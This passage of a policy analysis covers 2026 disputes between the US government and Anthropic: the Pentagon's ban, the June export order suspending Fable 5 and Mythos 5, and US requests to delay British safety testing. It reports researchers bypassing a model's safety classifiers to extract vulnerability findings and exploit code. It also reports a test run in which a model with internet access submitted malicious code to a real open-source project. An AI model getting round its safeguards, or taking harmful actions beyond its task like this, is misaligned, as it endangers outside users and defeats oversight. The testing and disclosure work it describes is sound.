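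Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling leaves civilian agencies free to use Claude, provided the ruling survives the appeal.

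### Who should decide what the military may do

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. The appeals court majority wrote that it is "the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Having to consult a supplier would be a poor arrangement during a missile attack. By Michael's account, Anthropic said during negotiations in December 2025 that officials who wanted an exception to one of the bans would have to call the company in real time.

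Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic gave different reasons for its two bans. It defended the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. This is a claim about the product, and Anthropic is well placed to make it because it built and tested Claude. The Pentagon runs its own tests, so it could have answered with evidence.

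The surveillance ban depended more on a political judgement. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an analyst might lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and compile a file on each person. A promise to obey the law offers little protection if no law forbids this. Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that Congress, not a software company, should fill the gap. That is a good reason for Congress to act, but it does not oblige a company to help with the surveillance in the meantime.

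The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since both accept that the Pentagon can stop buying Claude and that Anthropic can decline to sell it on the Pentagon's terms. Accountability does not require the government to penalise a company for declining. The government did have one practical reason to do more than end its own purchases, because a contractor could bring Claude back inside another product. But Michael didn't mention this problem in his memo, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with it. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

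### The terms OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It published part of the agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, so readers can partly compare its terms with the limits Anthropic wanted to keep.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's terms as first published |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, apart from the two bans | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
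| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons", consistent with existing legal authorities |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | A stated red line against directing autonomous weapons, and no models on devices in the field |
| Automated decisions | No separate ban | A stated red line against high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores |
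| Enforcement | Contract only; Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude | Cloud only; OpenAI runs and updates its own filters |

OpenAI's surveillance clause is weaker. The word "unconstrained" could allow monitoring that follows some rules, and "private information" may not cover what people post publicly. The clause also refers to existing law, which Amodei considered inadequate. OpenAI later revised the wording, but readers still disagreed about whether the new version closed the loopholes.

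OpenAI may be better able to enforce its red lines, however. Because its models run only in the cloud with its own filters, it says it can check independently that the military stays within them. Anthropic had no way to do this. OpenAI therefore kept more technical control over a working military system than Anthropic ever had, which makes the Pentagon's stated fear of Anthropic harder to understand.

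Elon Musk's xAI also has an agreement for classified systems. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said xAI and OpenAI had both accepted a compromise that Anthropic was offered and rejected. He said the compromise referred to existing legal authorities and included agreed safety mechanisms. That description is too general to show whether xAI's clauses match OpenAI's.

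### Whom the limits protect

Anthropic's surveillance ban did not protect foreigners abroad. The court record describes it as a ban on mass surveillance "of Americans", while Amodei's statement calls it a ban on mass "domestic" surveillance. An American in Paris might be covered only by the first description, and a Brazilian student in Boston only by the second. Neither covers a Brazilian in São Paulo. OpenAI's term "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so it would probably exclude the student too.

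Anthropic was open about this. In the same statement, Amodei supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". He presented Anthropic's military work as a way to defend the United States and other democracies, but Lin mentions no exception for spying on democratic countries when describing the rules.

The ban on autonomous weapons does more to protect foreigners, since American forces would mostly use such weapons abroad. But Anthropic based it on what AI can reliably do today. If Claude became reliable enough, that reason would no longer apply, and the people at risk would have no say in whether Anthropic kept the ban.

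Brazil's government could infer from this that Anthropic will resist the US government over some uses of Claude, but not over spying on Brazil as such. An American agency could use Claude to analyse intercepted Brazilian messages, or to help break into a Brazilian network, without violating the terms Anthropic fought to keep. The dispute produced no evidence either way on whether Anthropic shares its Brazilian customers' conversations with American intelligence, because it was about what the military does with its own copy of Claude.

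### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the label. One partner switched to a rival model for a civilian contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising. Neither argument establishes the real cost. Anthropic made its estimate to support its request for a court order, and assumed that all the measures would take effect. Lin had blocked most of them within a month, so the later growth doesn't show what effect the measures would have had. It is also unclear whether Anthropic kept its existing federal contracts. The government argued in Lin's court that they had not been terminated,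 but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its own.

Divisions within the government helped Anthropic. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, which could help defend computer networks. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. In September a Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by the Commerce Secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). As Norris would expect, the government struggled to isolate a company whose product some of its own agencies wanted.

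Anthropic kept both bans, which shows that a lab can hold to a commitment its own government opposes if it can afford to lose the contract and a court limits the punishment. A smaller company might not have survived the wait for a ruling. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so the case may also discourage other suppliers from setting limits.

The refusal did less to restrain the military, which could turn to OpenAI and xAI. It also tested only Anthropic's freedom to decline a contract. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have replaced the negotiation with a legal order. In June, Anthropic received a legal order about foreign users and obeyed it.

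## The June 2026 export order and government control of access

The dispute behind that order began with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April. It could find previously unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By July, US officials had a say in who could use such models, and allied governments were asking both Washington and the labs for access.

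### How access to Mythos Preview became a favour

Anthropic's scheme, Project Glasswing, started with 12 American technology and financial companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

The restriction had a sound safety reason, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But it left everyone outside the scheme less protected than those inside. If an American bank can search its code with Mythos Preview and a Brazilian bank can't, attackers who later get a similar tool will find the Brazilian bank an easier target. Foreign governments and companies soon asked to join.

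The White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the scheme, for a total of roughly 120. It cited security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Press reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

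The additions damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched its next models.

No known export control covered Mythos Preview, so Anthropic apparently had no legal duty to submit its list. Submitting the list gave US officials influence over a choice that Anthropic had made on safety grounds. A foreign applicant now had to convince Anthropic that it would use the model responsibly and also avoid alarming US officials. A rejected applicant might never learn whether Anthropic or the government had turned it down. The European Union negotiated with Anthropic for weeks and received an offer of access in early June, but lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

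### A voluntary scheme and a new model

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited AI developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the NSA would run classified tests of the models' cyberattack skills. The results would determine which models the scheme covered. Developers and officials would jointly choose the trusted partners that got early access. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stresses in its summary that the order created no mandatory licensing.

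Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the Fable 5 launch several times and that nobody had objected.

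Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, so a request that gets past them may still be harmless. Much of the later argument was about whether a reported bypass had given access to dangerous abilities or only to harmless requests blocked as a safety margin.

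Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found the bypass. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyberattack skills of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

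### What happened on 12 June

The administration and Anthropic agree that officials asked the company to act before issuing an order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he refused. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior official who claimed to have spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat".

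Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have spent hours pressing for a withdrawal without giving Anthropic the evidence it needed to judge their request. But the two sides disagree about how much warning the company had, and neither has published a record of the calls.

They also disagreed about the danger. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. The South Korean site Digital Today reports that the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and decided the evidence was sufficient. Bessent told Amodei he was making the wrong decision.

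Anthropic later tested eight other models, including a small model of its own and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was out of proportion to it.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that this finding gave attackers little they could not already get. It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was more capable than the other eight. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic responds that the bypass never gave access to those greater capabilities. The government has published nothing that contradicts this.

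Officials may also have been worried about China. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the bypass, though the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order at 5:21 p.m. It gave no reason for the restrictions. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched both models off.

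### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

In his letter, Lutnick required a licence to supply either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the wording and mentions a threat of civil and criminal penalties.

The second part of the rule relies on deemed exports. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the person's home country. The usual case is an engineer on a work visa who sees secret designs in a company's laboratory. The company can need a licence to show her the designs even if she never takes them abroad.

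Under Lutnick's letter, a Brazilian programmer in São Paulo would lose access to Fable 5 because the model would be going abroad. An American colleague there would apparently lose it too, since the letter covered every destination. A Brazilian student in Boston would lose it as a foreign person, but a Brazilian with US permanent residence would not, because the export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

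To separate these people from other users, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location, citizenship and immigration status. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Greenberg Traurig's legal guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule could also cover foreigners who reached a model indirectly, through another company's software. If a Boston hospital's scheduling program sent requests to Fable 5, for example, Anthropic might see only the hospital's account, not the nurse who typed the request. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by suspending access for everyone.

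The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

### Was it an export at all?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company about a new licence requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that this letter had no interagency review.

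Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation was an odd basis for a rule that also applied to civilian users in other countries, such as a British hospital. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

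Even if the government could control the models, a customer who uses one probably does not receive an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters, design or code. The export-control bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. There is a stronger case that Anthropic employees who work directly with the parameters receive an export.

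The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay's counter-argument is that a skilled programmer can, with effort, partly reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of an ordinary program, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer count as a release of the model.

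The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not identify any such answers or items.

Not every lawyer thought the government had overreached. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. On this view, stopping access first and settling the technical dispute later was the cautious course. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't explain why a customer's question and the model's answer amount to a release.

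A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably made a quick ruling on their legality less likely. The administration had also abandoned a more suitable tool in 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a specific export category for model parameters.

### Britain, Evian and Brussels

British ministers spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). An official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, 2026).

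The official had a point if the order's purpose was safety, because a faulty safeguard is just as faulty for British users. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for one country. Still, British users were treated no better than anyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

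The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 June. At dinner that evening, representatives of several member countries asked Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to the best American models. They argued that this access would help them defend their networks against rivals, especially China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory and says nothing was agreed.

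President Emmanuel Macron of France took up the idea with the leaders and technology executives two days later. He had planned to push for European access and had discussed options with Amodei, a diplomat told Bloomberg (*Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). But the two-hour lunch did not address the suspension directly, according to Arthur Mensch, head of the French lab Mistral. The leaders discussed common standards for frontier models and how to keep the models from China. Macron announced a platform on which democracies would define these standards, with a ministerial meeting to follow in September.

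Mensch distrusted the plan and told Politico that American companies could use standards to make themselves "unassailable" abroad (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). Mistral competes with those companies, so he had a commercial reason to object. But his warning also applies to the trusted partner idea, because the allies, by asking to join, accepted that Washington would decide who was trusted.

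Other leaders at Evian were more direct. DW reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Mark Carney of Canada compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against making critical infrastructure depend on a single provider.

The European Commission first responded that American measures should not discriminate against partners. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). At Evian, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, avoided a public quarrel and spoke of shared security interests.

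The European Commission had negotiated with Anthropic earlier in the month, but it then had to open talks with the White House, since the US government could overrule the company. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

### The conditions for lifting the controls

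Lutnick began to loosen the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a clause that let him change the list "at any time". All the approved organisations were American, so Brazil's central bank still had no access, even though a Brazilian engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 again.

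On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public in supported countries | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public in supported countries | Approved American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over others |

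As the last row shows, access to Mythos 5 still depended on the US government after the export licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before restoring access for its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the three conditions listed in Lutnick's letter lifting the controls: Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, help develop standards for future releases, and report malicious activity to the government.

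Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already held that view of the old safeguards on 12 June, the order would be hard to defend as a response to weak safeguards. But this is Anthropic's account, and it doesn't include the date when CAISI reached that view.

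In its own announcement, Anthropic made commitments beyond the three conditions. It promised US agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. It also said it would show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic did not say which ones the government had asked for.

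Users everywhere benefit if these tests improve Fable 5's safeguards. But Anthropic made the new promises only to the US government. Officials in Brasília or Brussels would have to rely on Washington or Anthropic for the test results.

### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

OpenAI faced similar pressure without a public order. In late June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that these were American companies and organisations that the White House had approved. OpenAI complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

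Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and in July the White House announced one, named Gold Eagle. Companies report flaws to it, and federal agencies help check the reports, decide which are most urgent and coordinate repairs. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from other departments. The White House announcement (2026) does not mention approving access to AI models.

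According to Quartz (2026), a person familiar with the programme told CNBC that it would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. CNBC's sources also said that the government would have to explicitly approve Anthropic's Glasswing list and the list for OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak. Constantin recounts that a White House official replied that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

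The official was right about the text of the executive order, which requires no licence. But Lutnick had just posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In June, an official had also told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

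Kessler's testimony to Congress shows how both descriptions can be accurate. Asked what would make the next lab come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary process. A lab can legally decline to take part, but officials may respond with another letter.

There is good evidence that companies needed approval in practice. The evidence that Gold Eagle granted it is much weaker, because it comes from an anonymous source and the clearinghouse has a different job in the published description.

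### A list with no published rules

On 4 August, White House staff showed the finished voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, but did not plan to publish it. Sources described parts of it to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, so no single office is responsible.

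The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. A foreign company that could not get GPT-5.6 could download a Chinese alternative. Sacks wrote that this was "how you lose the AI race".

Foreign governments could not learn whether they were eligible for the trusted partner list. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Much of the American industry was just as puzzled. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but nobody outside the administration seemed to understand how the list worked.

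A government that wants early access to an American model can't look up who decides, what they consider or how to appeal. The rules for arms sales are public, including the value at which Congress must receive notice of a missile sale and how long the review will last. The good security reason for keeping the test questions secret doesn't apply to the rules for requesting access. If the questions were public, a developer could prepare a model to pass them, and a hostile state could learn what the agencies fear.

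### Safety, denial or improvisation

The order makes some sense as a safety measure. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards was exceptionally good at cyberattacks, so officials had reason to worry about any hole in those safeguards. They first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, which fits a fear of attacks better than a wish to exclude foreigners. They may have used export law only because it was the fastest power available. They restored access to Fable 5 once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique.

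On the public evidence, a few days of closer testing with the government, or a temporary block on security-related requests, would have been a more proportionate first step than the order. The government never showed that the bypass gave attackers anything new, and it allowed the continued sale of weaker models that could produce the same demonstration. The order also took the models away from people who repair software. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against it, according to DW.

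A desire to keep the technology from rivals explains the continued limits on Mythos 5 and the American-only release of GPT-5.6 better than it explains the June order. Some facts about the order do fit that motive. The NSA had pressed for controls before the bypass came to light, the argument over the Korean company was about China, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. But Anthropic already barred users in China, and cutting off British and European defenders did nothing to weaken Beijing. A government mainly trying to keep the technology from rivals would also not have let Fable 5 return worldwide within three weeks.

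The order looks improvised. Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing on 2 June, and ten days later his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement. Officials did not object to the launch, but then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to reverse it. They relied on a regulation written for military-intelligence users in a few countries. The order also cut off allies just as the government's AI export programme was trying to win foreign customers. Chatham House calls the policy volatile and argues that it weakened the cooperation needed to manage shared risks.

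Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was an attack on the company or extreme hawkishness about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The limits on GPT-5.6 partly support him, because OpenAI had signed the Pentagon's terms and still had to restrict the model's release. But officials may still have had less patience with Anthropic on 12 June than they would have had with another company.

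Officials most likely had a real security worry and used the most readily available tool without thinking through its effects on allies. The NSA's review of Amazon's findings could change that judgement if it showed a danger that the published evidence doesn't. Improvisation explains the August framework less well, because officials spent two months preparing it. By then they knew that allies wanted to join the trusted partner list, but they still didn't publish a way to apply.

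## Foreign safety testers and regulators, September to December 2026

Allied governments wanted to use new American models, and Britain also wanted to test them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had examined many of them before release, until the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to let US agencies test new models first. The European Union has legal powers over the labs that Britain lacks, but it usually sees their models later. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both found weaknesses in cryptography and had to decide whom to tell.

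### How Britain came to test American models

In June 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the country early access to their models for safety research. His government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and that only new legislation could give it that power.

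The arrangement let Britain start testing without waiting for Parliament, and it let the labs have skilled people attack their models without giving a regulator power to block a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

British officials also learned from early testing how fast the danger was growing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyberattack skills were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

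AISI could test model versions that ordinary customers never see. In July it ran Mythos 5 with its cyberattack safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such a test shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed its filters.

In the July tests, the model had internet access and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 19 incidents across 10 of the runs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests afterwards.

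### Washington asks to go first

In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said in its announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

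On 22 September, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan.

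The senior official gave two reasons. The government wanted American systems to be secure before the labs shared new models with partners, and this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The second claim is hard to check. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier. That fits the policy if US agencies had already finished with the model, but nobody has published the order in which the two governments tested it.

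Security is a sensible reason to delay a wide release, since American agencies could use the extra time to repair flaws before more people had the model. It is a weaker reason to delay access for a small group of government testers, who could have looked for flaws at the same time. The July accident does show that even careful testers can let a dangerous model reach the internet, but the official quoted by Politico did not mention the accident.

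That accident may have made Anthropic more willing to withhold Mythos 5.1, but the US government's request is the more likely cause. AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, as eWeek points out, even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations. Anthropic's announcement mentioned the US government, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the decision to the White House.

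### Britain's response and the October reversal

British officials avoided a public quarrel. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. The spokesperson added that AI risks "do not stop at national borders".

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes two reactions to the episode. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less. No official is known to have linked testing to speech rules, but Byrne's remark shows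 how easily a safety arrangement could become leverage in an unrelated dispute.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn its request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for this, and AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. The actual interruption was longer, at least for Anthropic's models.

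The Straits Times reported that the White House and the two labs did not immediately comment on the reversal. Neither its report nor Butcher's mentions a written agreement, so Washington could make the same request before the next launch, and AISI would have no more right to refuse than it had in September.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access and help build a British industry of private testing companies, which could adopt its free testing software, Inspect, as their standard tool. They also propose research into how to verify claims about AI systems and trace the actions of AI agents. This work would be useful, but Inspect still needs a model to test, and a British company would have no stronger claim than AISI to a model that the US government wanted to keep within the country.

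### Delay and refusal

The White House asked for a delay, which can affect a tester's work very little or prevent almost all of it. Suppose a lab finishes a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 10 April. If US agencies take 30 days and AISI goes next, AISI has about ten days. Its staff would have to drop their slower experiments, and the lab would have little time to fix what they found. If the lab launches on 31 March instead, AISI gets no access before the public does, even though nobody has refused it access.

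AISI could then test the public version like any other customer. The filters that it can normally ask a lab to switch off would stay on, and attackers would have the model at the same time as AISI. AISI could still warn British hospitals and banks, and its findings might improve the next version.

A refusal removes that fallback, and the delay had much the same effect for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not sell the model in Britain, so AISI could not open an account and would have to rely on what Anthropic or the US government chose to tell it. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, but cautioned that these figures do not predict how the models behave in real use. AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in July and was unusually well placed to check whether its successor was better.

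Butcher's account of the reversal does not make clear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

### The unpublished American framework

The request followed the sequence in Executive Order 14409, the June order that set up voluntary federal testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". If AISI counts as one of those partners, the White House was asking the labs to follow the order's voluntary framework.

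The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft had allowed 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. American testing also depends on the labs' consent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But US officials had shown in June that they could restrict a model's distribution if a lab did not cooperate, a power AISI lacks.

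The White House kept its detailed August framework private, although *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only the framework's tests and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that the framework was complete. An official gave no details of what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The start date was also undisclosed, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News reported that the document was still unpublished as of 10 September.

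The executive order gives outsiders only an outline of the testing. It provides for tests of cyberattack skills but does not mention biological weapons or any other danger. It allows agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but does not mention allied governments.

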